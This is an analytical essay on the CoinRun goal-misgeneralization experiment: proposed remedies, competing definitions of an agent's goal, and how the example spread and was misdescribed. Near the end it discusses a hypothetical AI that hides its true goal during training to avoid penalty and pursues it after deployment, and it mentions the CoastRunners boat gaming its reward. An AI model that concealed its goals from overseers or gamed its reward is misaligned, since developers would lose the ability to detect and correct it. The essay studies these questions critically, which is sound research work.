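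Also, one bit is enough only if there are two hypotheses and one of them is right. The agents that learned to reach a yellow line in a maze could have been following its red channel, its green channel or its shape. Choosing among eight hypotheses would take three yes-or-no answers, and the person would have to tell from a few pictures what each hypothesis rewards.

### A language model as the judge

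Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to judge the agent's behavior. They tested the idea in a maze rather than on CoinRun, using the experiment in which Langosco and colleagues had varied the size of the region where the cheese could be during training. They used sizes from 1, where the cheese is always in the upper right corner, to 10.

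The researchers trained an agent with the normal reward for two-thirds of its 75 million timesteps and sampled 300 of its attempts. They gave GPT-4 Turbo text versions of mazes and the agent's paths through them, and asked how the training might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80% of queries, the answer included the problem that the cheese and its location always went together. The answers also listed other possible problems, such as larger mazes, moving walls and fake cheeses. The researchers, who already knew about the corner, chose which suggestion to follow and set these others aside.

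Next, they ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and recorded 158 attempts. They formed 1,800 pairs of attempts from mazes of equal size and had GPT-4 choose the better attempt in each pair. GPT-4 tended to favor whichever attempt came second (56% of the time, against 43% for the first), so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

These choices served to train a reward model, a network that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. If the numbers for two attempts add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first is

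e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

For example, totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to bring these predictions closer to GPT-4's choices.

The agent then trained for its remaining 25 million timesteps in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the usual reward. At seven of the ten region sizes, it did better in the test than an agent that kept the usual reward throughout, and at the other three it did about equally well. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was no gain at size 1.

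Ordinary CoinRun most resembles the size 1 mazes, because the coin is always at the end of the level. In those mazes, reaching the cheese always means reaching the corner, so even a perfect reward model would reward both equally. A better language model wouldn't change this. ACE avoids the problem by letting the agent practice in situations where achieving one objective doesn't also achieve the other.

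GPT-4 could judge the agent without being good at the game. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer, but it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. It needed to know the goal, and the prompts stated that the mouse was supposed to get to the cheese. The method therefore turns a written description of the intended objective into a reward, which is useful when a designer can describe the objective but can't measure it.

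### Asking a mentor for help

An agent could detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask for help, instead of finding out the objective in advance. In an experiment by Trinh and colleagues, the agent could ask an expert to choose its next action. The team tested different rules for when to ask on 1,000 levels with moved coins, comparing how many coins the agent collected at a given rate of asking.

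Five of the rules measured the actor's uncertainty, using the probability of its most likely action, the probability of the action it had sampled, the raw score behind either one, or the spread of the probabilities. The researchers set the thresholds on ordinary levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of the values recorded on those levels, so it asked on about 20% of steps there.

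Agents using any of the five uncertainty rules did better than the unaided agent, even when they asked for help very rarely, and there was no significant difference between the rules. Rules based on Deep SVDD did better. Deep SVDD is an anomaly detector that learns to fit ordinary observations into the smallest possible sphere and flags those too far from its center as unusual. But an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than agents using any of the five uncertainty rules and about as well as those using Deep SVDD.

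The researchers suspect that timing explains this. The uncertainty rules mostly called in the expert at the right-hand wall, while random requests also brought it in near the beginning and middle of the level. Better timing could have helped a great deal. The two helpers trained on moved-coin levels far outperformed every other rule, and even the expert playing alone, but unlike the other rules, they learned from rewards for moved coins.

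In a 2026 follow-up that Plaut summarizes, Czempin and colleagues changed the arrangement so that the mentor plays the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Their baseline gave the mentor a random share of levels from the start. If the mentor plays 30% of levels this way, the average score should move 30% of the way from the agent's score to the mentor's, so a useful rule for asking has to beat that. The two best rules were to ask when the agent's highest action probability was low and to ask with a small fixed probability at each step. More sophisticated methods, including Deep SVDD, didn't beat the baseline.

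A fixed probability works well, even though it ignores everything happening in the game, because the agent has more chances to ask for help the longer it stays in a level. If the probability were 0.2% per step, an agent would ask on only 18% of levels where it touches the coin after 100 steps, but on 86% of levels where it misses the coin and stays until step 1,000. Most requests therefore come from levels where something has gone wrong, and the mentor can still go back for the coin.

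Plaut points out that this works only if the wrong objective is harmless, as it is in CoinRun. If the agent did damage on the way, a request after several hundred steps would be too late.

Plaut calls the success of all these methods moderate at best. The average scores on the published graph range from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so even the unaided agent seems to have collected far more moved coins than the one Aligned AI tested. Because the two setups evidently differ, their percentages can't be used to judge whether ACE or a mentor works better.

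*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control on 19 tasks, including CoinRun. It changed the difficulty of the CoinRun levels but did not move the coin, so its results concern capability failures. No method came first on more than three tasks, and asking at random again beat more complex rules on several tasks.

In that study, the agent had no chance to practice with the expert before the test. The researchers chose how readily it should ask the expert for help by imitating the test on the training levels, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as its expert. On most tasks, this worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the test, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. A designer who has never seen the new levels may therefore find it hard to set even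 a simple rule for when the agent should ask for help.

### An adversary that chooses the training levels

The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does reward the agent on levels where the proxy and the intended objective differ. It belongs here because the designer doesn't have to identify those levels or make them common. Instead, one part of the training algorithm, called the adversary, looks for levels with high regret:

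regret = best achievable average reward − the agent's average reward

Minimax-regret training aims to minimize an agent's worst regret over all the levels an adversary can choose. An agent that ignores coins but hits 55% of the moved ones by accident has a regret of 4.5 points on a moved-coin level, however rare those levels are in training. An adversary that searches for high regret should therefore keep choosing such levels until the agent learns to collect the coin.

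The paper proves two results that explain the difference from ordinary training. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and training may stop once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. If the levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal make up at most a share ε of training, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most ε on average, even if it earns nothing on those levels. Ordinary training can therefore end with such an agent, though it doesn't have to.

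The second result guarantees that if minimax-regret training produces an agent whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum, that agent also scores within ε of the best possible average on any mix of the available levels. An agent that can see the entire level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum worst regret is zero and the trained agent's worst regret is at most ε. Its regret on any later mix can't exceed its worst regret, because the adversary could have chosen that mix. CoinRun agents see only part of the level, so a weaker version of the guarantee would apply, with an allowance for regret that no agent could avoid.

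The experiments used three grid games modeled on other examples of goal misgeneralization, and did not include CoinRun. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. Ordinary training needed a fairly large share of them:

| Game | Intended objective | Proxy | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
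| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

They compared this with two kinds of adversary. PLR samples levels from the usual generator, keeps those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also randomly edits the levels it keeps to produce similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some did so with even fewer.

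The results depended heavily on how the adversary estimated regret. When it used the exact best achievable score for each level, ACCEL was robust in all three games, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000. That score can be calculated exactly in a small grid game but rarely elsewhere. The more practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average score on a level from the highest score it has ever earned there.

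That estimate is too low when the agent has never reached a level's highest possible score. If a level offers three points but the agent has never earned more than one there, its estimated regret is zero when it earns one again, and the adversary has no reason to keep the level. This was a problem in Keys and Chests, where distinguishing levels had few chests and the agent was unlikely to score highly by chance. ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse there than ordinary training.

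Regret should be easier to estimate in CoinRun. An agent that ignores coins still hits about half of them, so after a few attempts at a moved-coin level, its highest recorded score would often be 10, while its average would stay well below that. The adversary would then have a good estimate of the regret. This is an inference from the accidental hits, and an experiment could test it.

The standard CoinRun generator would still be a problem because it never produces a moved coin, and PLR can only repeat levels that the generator has produced. ACCEL also edits levels, but the edits in its main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the edits could do this, ACCEL succeeded even with no distinguishing levels in the original training set. In CoinRun, ACCEL would need an edit that can move the coin.

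### What the designer has to know in advance

The methods ask different things of a designer who has only ordinary CoinRun levels to begin with:

| Method | Tested on | Are levels with the objectives separated needed before use? | Source of information about the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | CoinRun | Yes, without rewards | One choice by a person, or none for the prudent version |
| Language-model feedback | Procgen maze | Yes, without rewards | A written description of the goal |
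| Asking a mentor | CoinRun | No | A mentor who knows the goal |
| Minimax regret | Three grid games | Yes, with correct rewards, but they can be very rare | The reward itself |

ACE requires the least knowledge of the proxy. The designer doesn't have to suspect that the agent is heading for the wall, as long as moved-coin levels are available and someone can recognize the right hypothesis. Language-model feedback can help a designer notice the proxy, but it needs training levels where the two objectives already differ a little, which ordinary CoinRun doesn't provide.

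Minimax-regret training suits a designer with a good simulator. The designer needs a level generator broad enough to include the relevant change and a reward that stays correct when that change occurs. The adversary can then search for the important levels. The designer must still let the coin's position vary, but this is much easier than guessing exactly which variation matters, because the designer could let nearly everything vary.

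Of these remedies, only a mentor could help with a change nobody anticipated before deployment, because a mentor can respond to whatever happens. But the agent has to ask for help in time, and in CoinRun its confidence barely dropped when it passed a coin in an unusual place. The designer would therefore have to make the agent ask at random or on a timer, or have the mentor watch the whole level.

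## Does the result show that the agent had the wrong goal?

The remedies are all based on the assumption that the CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal. Whether it had a goal depends on how "goal" is defined. Researchers have used three main definitions, all of which are based on a system's behavior and don't require the network to represent the goal internally. The agent clearly meets the first definition, but it is less certain that it meets the other two.

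### A goal as a useful description

In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco used the term "behavioral objective" for whatever an agent appears to be optimizing. They treated this as equivalent to a goal under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has a goal and acts sensibly to achieve it. People do this with chess programs, because most people can predict a program's moves far better by assuming that it wants to win than by reading its code.

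By this standard, the CoinRun agent had a goal, but the wrong one. Someone who assumes that it wants to reach the end of the level can predict that it will jump the next saw, pass under a coin on a ledge and keep going, while someone who assumes that it wants the coin will often be wrong. Jacob Hilton's comment that the agent is "best described" as trying to get to the end is a judgment of this kind.

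Such a description may later need correcting. "Get to the end of the level" and "move right" predicted the same behavior until the team let the character walk through the end wall, and then only "move right" was correct.

A bigger problem is that almost any behavior fits some goal. An agent stuck against a crate does very well if its goal is to stand against that crate. The formal definition in *CoinRun*, Aligned AI's paper, has this weakness. Under that definition, an agent misgeneralizes if its behavior is close to optimal for the true reward only on the training levels, but close to optimal for some other reward on both the training and test levels. One can always construct a reward for which the agent's behavior is optimal, so without a limit on which rewards count, every capability failure would also be classed as misgeneralization.

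jbkjr and Langosco used the idea informally and said that a more rigorous definition would be desirable.

### Agent or device?

The 2022 paper supplied one, using Laurent Orseau's earlier work. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what a system does. In the first, the system is an agent that chooses its actions to achieve some reward. In the second, it is a device, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action without aiming at anything. Write τ for a trajectory, the record of everything the system does in one episode. The two explanations give it these probabilities:

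p_agt(τ) = Σ over R of p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ over d of p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

For every reward R that the system might be pursuing, the first line multiplies the probability that an agent pursuing R would behave this way by η_agt(R), which is how plausible R was beforehand. It then adds up the results. The second line does the same for every possible device d.

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test and p_agt(τ) is larger on average than p_dev(τ) over its test trajectories τ. We can then rank the possible goals R by their probability given τ, which is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R).

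This helps with the agent stuck against a crate. A reward for standing against that particular crate is one of a huge number of possible rewards, so it starts with a tiny probability. A simple rule like "always push right" explains the same behavior and starts with a higher probability.

The result depends on which rewards and devices are included in the sums, and on how an agent pursuing a given reward would behave. Langosco and colleagues mention that one could find out how it would behave by training a system on each reward and recording what it does, but they note that this usually takes too much computation. Even with enough computation, this method could not tell the two goals apart in CoinRun unless the training included levels with moved coins, because a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end would train the same network on ordinary levels.

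### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for a simple 20-by-20 grid, not for the CoinRun agent. They scripted four kinds of behavior for this test rather than training agents, and modeled one of them on the maze agents that went to the corner where the cheese used to be.

| Scripted behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
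| Takes the shortest path to a goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized route, then follows it (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The middle columns show negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing behavior, the difference of 15.9 means the trajectory is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. For the capability failure, the device explanation is slightly better. The method therefore put all four behaviors in the right category.

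The devices were at a considerable disadvantage, however, because the agents in this comparison received their row and column, while a device could detect only whether the cell in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. A device therefore had no basis for choosing when to turn in open space, so the calculation had to treat many of the turns on a direct path as luck. The test shows that the definition can separate clear cases when the two explanations have these inputs. It provides little evidence about CoinRun, where someone would have to decide how much of the picture a device can use.

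### Could the agent have gone for the coin?

Shah and colleagues added a condition. In their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation is capable of the intended task, but its behavior is consistent only with a different goal. A system is capable of a task if it would do the task well after a little tuning, such as brief additional training, where "a little" is relative to learning the task from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. They call their account of capability provisional.

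Under this definition, a system that can't do the intended task has a capability failure, however skillfully it does something else. The CoinRun agent can jump onto ledges and avoid enemies, but it may not be able to tell where the coin is. Langosco and colleagues allow for this in their introduction, writing that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". Trinh and colleagues concluded that their agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

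An example from Shah and colleagues suggests how they might treat an agent like that. They imagine an assistant that chooses flights by weighing the cost, the number of stops and whether any flight is at night. It is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because someone could change its weights to make it do so, but not of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because that would take a feature it doesn't have. An agent with no usable information about the coin seems to be in the same position.

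But tuning the CoinRun agent could change every layer of its network, while tuning the flight assistant changes only three numbers. If an early layer still responds to coins, as one seemed to in OpenAI's agent, a little training might be enough to connect that response to the agent's actions.

The closest thing to a test is the short retraining under ACE, which raised the share of moved coins collected from 59% to 72% in 100,000 timesteps. The definition requires comparing this result with that of a new network given the same training, which *CoinRun* does not report. A new network would probably have done badly, since 100,000 timesteps cover only about one and a half batches of play at the original team's settings. The retraining result is therefore some evidence that the default-trained agent was capable of getting the coin, though 72% may not count as doing the task well.

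The experiments with random coin placement can't show whether the agent had the wrong goal, because those agents saw moved coins from the start of training. A better test would compare an agent trained only with the coin at the far right of the level to an untrained network. Both would get the same amount of training on levels where the coin has been moved, with a reward for collecting it, and the test would measure how quickly each improves.

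Members of the original team acknowledged in 2021 that their agents had failed to learn a general ability to pursue the coin. They still found it more natural to say that the agents had learned to get through levels and had used that ability for the wrong objective. They regarded failures of capability and failures of goal as two ends of a spectrum. CoinRun is closer to a failure of goal because the agent kept so much of its skill, but whether it could find the coin is still a question about its capabilities.

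### Was there a right answer to learn?

One objection is that the agent did nothing wrong. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so heading for the end worked as well as heading for the coin. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) makes this ambiguity precise with a "training-compatible goal set", the reward functions consistent with what the trained agent does in the situations it met during training. In CoinRun, the paper's first example, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end.

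Langosco and colleagues agree that training left the objective underspecified, and they consider this the problem, because a designer can give a correct reward and still get a system that pursues something else. They also treat a goal as wrong relative to what the designer wanted. When agents trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead, they call this goal misgeneralization, provided that the agents were meant to collect lines rather than gems.

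The designers' intention is clearer in CoinRun than in that maze. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers have in mind), the design objective (what they build into the training) and the revealed objective (what best describes the resulting behavior). In CoinRun, the ideal and design objectives agree, but the revealed objective differs from both. When the reward is wrongly specified, as in the boat race, the ideal and design objectives differ before training begins.

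*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur in the same system. A designer might reward slightly the wrong thing, and the system might then learn to pursue something other than what was rewarded.

The objection is still right that the agent had no way to work out that the coin mattered. A human player would probably guess this, but only from experience with other games. The agent that followed a bot through colored spheres could in principle have noticed that following the wrong bot was reducing its reward, because its observations included its recent reward. The CoinRun agent had no such information. Its failure is therefore good evidence that a correct reward may not be enough to determine what an agent learns, but it isn't evidence that the agent reasoned badly.

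### A goal or a habit?

One can also accept that the agent did the wrong thing but deny that "move right" is a goal, since a wind-up toy moves forward without wanting to get anywhere. jbkjr and Langosco themselves called "move right" an "action space proxy", meaning the agent had replaced the reward with a simple pattern of actions. In 2022, the team renamed it a "directional proxy" and used "location proxy" for the corner in the maze and for what the critic assigned high value in CoinRun.

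The agent-or-device comparison gives the objection some support. Suppose a character in the gridworld walks straight right across an empty floor until it reaches the edge. One device in four moves right whenever the cell ahead is empty, so on the scale used in the table, the device explanation has a penalty of log 4, or about 1.4. The agent explanation has to pick out a goal from as many as 400 squares. Even if all 20 squares along the right-hand edge explained the walk equally well, its penalty would be log 20, or about 3. Allowing for random moves would add a similar amount to both penalties. The device explanation therefore has the lower penalty, so the walker does not count as having a goal.

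The CoinRun agent jumps over saws and gets past moving enemies. A device explanation needs a separate instruction for each of these hazards. The agent explanation can cover them all by assuming that the agent wants to get as far right as possible, since it has to stay alive to do that. The more kinds of hazard the agent handles, the better the agent explanation should do. It may well be the better explanation in CoinRun, but this is a guess because no one has done the calculation.

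Shah and colleagues similarly require that the goal in each of their own examples correspond to a nontrivial task on which the system scores close to the best possible. Getting to the end of a CoinRun level is not trivial, since a blind policy finishes only about half of all levels. But much of the skill is in staying alive, which the agent would need whatever it was heading for.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, suggest a way to distinguish outcomes an agent intends from those its actions merely produce. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

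An equivalent in CoinRun would be a moving walkway that carries the character to the right while it stands still. If the agent ran only to get farther right, it would no longer need to run. But this behavioral test works only if the agent adapts when its situation changes. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioral definition matches one based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences only if the agent is "robustly optimal". The CoinRun agent has never encountered a walkway and does not learn during the test, so it might keep pressing right whether or not it had a goal.

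The behavior would be easier to interpret in levels where the character has to go left for a while before it can continue right. An agent that managed this detour would be using different actions to reach the same place, which a habit of pressing right can't explain. If the agent got stuck, it might only be because it had never learned to turn back.

The maze agents already do something like this, since walls often force them to turn left or down on the way to their corner. So they are a better example of an agent with a wrong goal than the CoinRun agent, even though CoinRun is simpler to explain.

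### When the actor and the critic disagree

In the test with the passable wall, the actor kept moving right while the critic, which is part of the same network, gave its highest values near the wall. One could conclude from this that the agent has no single goal.

All three definitions avoid this problem because they concern behavior, which only the actor produces. Langosco and colleagues count the mismatch as another example of goal misgeneralization.

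The disagreement matters more to someone who thinks of a goal as something stored in the network that guides its choices. They might expect the agent's evaluations to match its actions, and in this test they didn't. But this is only weak evidence against a stored goal, because the critic doesn't influence the agent's actions after training. The actor could have an objective that the critic's estimates don't reveal.

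### Claims the team did not make

In mesa-optimization, a trained model has itself learned to run an optimization process, for example by searching through possible plans for the one that best achieves some objective. A stored goal is central to this idea, but Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimization. An agent can misgeneralize without searching. A model that does search might have the objective its designers intended, though it could still be a problem if it pursued that objective by means they didn't want.

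Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the model searches for ways to achieve an explicitly represented objective. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct, though they add that the difference could disappear if "mesa-optimization" were defined broadly enough. On either view, running past a coin is not evidence that the agent is carrying out such a search.

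The team also became more careful in its claims. The 2021 post calls it "clear" that the agent had learned to reach the far right end instead of pursuing the coin. The 2022 paper describes its behavioral objectives as hypotheses and accepts that other objectives might explain the same behavior. It argues that for its purposes "it is enough to show that a plausible proxy objective exists".

Later accounts are often less cautious. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* states that the agent "in fact learns" to go to the end of the level. That adequately summarizes the original test, but an agent with that goal would have no reason to continue through the wall.

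## Why did CoinRun become the standard example?

The experiment has become a common way to explain goal misgeneralization, despite the dispute over whether the agent had a goal. This is roughly what the original team had hoped for from the start. Aligned AI's *CoinRun* (2023) presents the experiment as one of the "key standard challenges" in the area. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduces it as a "well-known toy example", and *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI systems, refers to "the classic CoinRun experiment".

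### The boat that CoinRun was meant to match

The team modeled its example on the *CoastRunners* boat, which circled for points instead of finishing its race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

Teachers and researchers have used the boat example ever since. DeepMind (2020) reused the clip to explain how extra rewards along the way can change what an agent learns, and Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) uses it as a discussion exercise, almost nine years after OpenAI published the clip.

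jbkjr and Langosco announced the CoinRun result on a forum where many readers already considered the problem obvious. The people they hoped to convince were machine learning researchers elsewhere, especially those who study how systems cope with unfamiliar data.

### First reactions

The post drew only four comments, not counting a moderator's note. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, liked the "cute videos" but found their online folder hard to navigate. Nanda thought the boat clip had succeeded largely because it was funny and easy to share, and suggested making a similar one for CoinRun, with 5 to 10 seconds of the agent in training followed by 5 to 10 seconds of the same agent in the test. A commenter on the 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* had a similar idea and supplied two looping GIFs at a steady speed for people to use in presentations.

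Rohin Shah posted a draft summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research. It also covered the maze and the game with keys and chests, but Shah singled out CoinRun because it was "particularly clear" there that the agent was still capable but was not pursuing the intended objective. Shah had advised the project, so his assessment was not independent.

Jacob Hilton, who was more independent, accepted the team's description of the agent's behavior and criticized only their analysis of the agent's network. Most later retellings omit that analysis.

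### How the example spread

The team led with CoinRun in its slides when it presented its paper at ICML in July 2022. DeepMind researchers featured it less prominently that October. Shah and colleagues put their replication in an appendix to their paper, with other examples from earlier work. Their public announcement, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), opened with the agent that follows a bot through colored spheres, and invited readers to add cases to a public spreadsheet. But the paper's video page starts with CoinRun.

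Courses and surveys soon covered goal misgeneralization. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gave it a separate unit in a 2023 course. That unit centers on the DeepMind paper, so students may have seen the colored spheres example before CoinRun. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, uses CoinRun to illustrate the problem.

In January 2025, Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated explainers, used CoinRun as the main AI example in a video on goal misgeneralization. The script compares CoinRun with human evolution, then uses the game to explain the four possible outcomes when an agent enters a new situation, depending on whether its skills and its goals each carry over.

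By 2026, some writers cited the study as an established result without describing the game. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about whether AI systems would let people override them, cites it to support the claim that a system whose designers specify a goal in terms of human welfare may learn a different goal.

These examples show that CoinRun has reached several kinds of audience, but not how often people choose it over the alternatives. It is best established as a way to explain goal misgeneralization, and researchers who want to measure the problem often use other environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, for instance, used three small grid games.

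### Why this game and not the others?

Anyone can check that CoinRun's reward is correct, because touching the coin earns points and nothing else does. It is much harder to check whether a language model was rewarded correctly. Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, misgeneralized when it competently answered harmful questions, such as how to commit crimes. In *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, DeepMind researchers explain that this is goal misgeneralization if the people providing the feedback would have preferred the model to decline. Otherwise, the feedback itself was at fault. They expect such cases to become harder to classify as systems become more complicated.

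The correct reward can't be the whole explanation, though, because the original paper's other examples had correct rewards too. The team also published the code for all of its Procgen experiments and trained the agents in much the same way, at the same low cost. These shared advantages may explain why the study became well known, but not why people remember the coin example better than the cheese example.

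The ease of training CoinRun agents probably helped the result's credibility more than its popularity. Aligned AI and DeepMind both trained agents that also ran past coins, so the original result is hard to dismiss as a fluke, but lecturers can show the clip without training anything.

The misleading pattern in CoinRun came with the game, whereas Langosco and colleagues created the one in the cheese maze by fixing the cheese in the corner for training, then testing on the original game. They also built the keys-and-chests game by adapting another one, so a skeptic has more to object to in both than in CoinRun.

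The wrong objective is also unusually easy to state. "Move right" predicts nearly everything the agent does. In the game with keys and chests, the agent collects too many keys but still opens chests, so its failure is a matter of degree. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports difficulty defining the proxy in its version of that game and counts keys instead. The relevant levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably overvaluing them.

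In the maze where an agent had to choose between color and shape, it went for the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line first. That is a strong preference, but a viewer could reasonably ask why the red line should be the right answer. The mistake in CoinRun is clearer to most viewers because the agent earns points only for the coin.

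The most important reason may be that the agent still plays well when it ignores the coin. Shah and colleagues require a good example to show capabilities that the system "visibly retains" in the new situation, and CoinRun shows them within seconds. The agent jumps over a saw, gets past an enemy and leaves the coin behind, so the viewer can see that it isn't simply broken.

Shah and colleagues reinterpret an image classifier's mistakes as a case of goal misgeneralization. Its developers deliberately trained it on photographs in which wolves always appeared with snow, and it then labeled any animal in snow a wolf and any other a husky. The lesson is similar to CoinRun's, but each mistake is a single wrong label, which gives a viewer much less information. Langosco and colleagues add that failures of capability are difficult to separate from failures of goal in systems that only label things.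 In a game, capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the world works, and the goal to understanding what earns reward.

It also helps that the viewer has to notice only one change, the coin's new position. Moving the coin also leaves the end wall bare, but the agent has usually passed the coin before it reaches the wall.

### What retellings get wrong

Aligned AI's default-trained agent got the coin on 59% of levels, mostly or entirely by accident. Langosco and colleagues allow for this in a caption, writing that the agent "often skips the coin", and *AI Alignment* similarly describes it as "often neglecting" coins. Rational Animations makes a different claim, describing the agent as "completely ignoring the coin". That is defensible because, as DeepMind's invisible-coin test suggests, an agent can ignore the coin and still run into it. But a reader who hears "ignores" will probably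 think the agent never gets the coin.

Shah and colleagues chose the first CoinRun clips on their page to show the agent missing the coin. They say so there and link to randomly selected episodes, but a short clip in a lecture is unlikely to include an accidental success, because that would only confuse the audience.

The EA Crux Project's web page *Goal Misgeneralization* makes a worse error by reversing the experiment. It calls CoinRun "perhaps the clearest demonstration" of the problem, but says the objective was to reach the end of the level, and its table says the agent went to the coin instead. It also misdescribes the game with keys and chests, presenting a surplus of keys as a problem of matching colors. The CoinRun mistake may come from familiarity with other games. In many platform games, the player wins by reaching the end, and coins are a bonus. Someone who half remembers the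 experiment could easily assume the usual rules apply and mistake what the agent actually did for what it was meant to do.

Confusing CoinRun with the boat leads people to claim that the reward was faulty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* avoids this mistake by stating that the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. *The Veto Variable* is less clear. It puts "correctly" in quotation marks and describes the reward as correct "in the training setting", which might suggest that the reward changed afterward. The reward stayed the same, since collecting a moved coin still earns it in full.

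Rational Animations also makes the discovery sound more accidental than it was. In its script, researchers try to train an agent to get the coin, notice that it has learned to go right, and then modify the game so that the coin's position varies. The team actually moved the coin hoping to see this failure, which makes the story weaker evidence that such failures turn up often in ordinary work.

The most consequential overstatement is about what was inside the network. *Institutional AI* counts CoinRun and similar studies as the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". But the behavior was hardly spontaneous, since running right and staying alive earned the full reward on every training level. The team also didn't show that the network contained a goal, let alone an optimizer, and it explicitly said it wasn't claiming to have found an optimizer.

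Where a writer puts the example can give the same impression. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines goal misgeneralization by a system's behavior, as Langosco and colleagues do, but the definition appears under the heading "Misaligned Internally-Represented Goals". A reader could easily think that the experiments had found such goals. BlueDot includes this paper in its course and warns students that Shah and colleagues define the problem in terms of undesirable behavior, while this paper approaches it differently.

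### Is a game built to fail a good way to teach the problem?

The main argument for CoinRun is that a student can know the reward exactly, see the one relevant change and rule out simple incompetence, which is rarely possible with a large system. Students with modest computing power can also repeat the experiment and try their own changes. Few could do that with DeepMind's example of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that asks unnecessary questions.

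The distinction is worth teaching because the two kinds of failure call for different responses. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a system that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates those results. Better predictions should reduce failures of capability. But if the evaluations are consistently biased, better predictions could make matters worse, because the system would pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

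CoinRun illustrates the distinction but not this danger, because even a very skillful agent that misses the coin only scores zero. The agent that follows a bot through colored spheres illustrates the danger better, because it did far worse than a random policy when it followed the wrong bot.

A harder objection is that an example built to fail can't show how common the failure is. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 firsthand accounts of AI systems behaving unexpectedly. The collection was meant for surprises that came up while researchers were working on something else, so it mostly leaves out highly staged tests of whether a system will manipulate or coerce people. The moved-coin experiment wouldn't meet that standard, because its team was looking for the behavior it found. The *CoastRunners* boat would, because OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark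 assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race.

DeepMind's researchers seem to have seen the value of an unplanned case. They introduced the colored spheres in their announcement as an example "that we didn't design", and they report in *More examples of goal misgeneralization* that neither this case nor InstructGPT needed any coaxing. Such cases are better evidence that the problem can arise in ordinary research, but they don't show how often it does. Neither does a curated collection of surprises, since nobody counts the systems that behaved as intended. An arranged example does little harm to a student who only needs to learn what goal misgeneralization is, provided the teacher mentions that it was arranged.

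Teachers can mislead students when they move from CoinRun to AI deception. Rational Animations and the DeepMind announcement both follow the example with a hypothetical system that behaves well in training because it knows its developers would otherwise penalize it, then pursues a different goal once they deploy it. CoinRun supports the premise that systems with identical behavior in training can behave differently later, but not the claim that a system would hide its goal to avoid being penalized. The CoinRun agent didn't know it was being trained, hid nothing, and kept running right in the test as it had in training.

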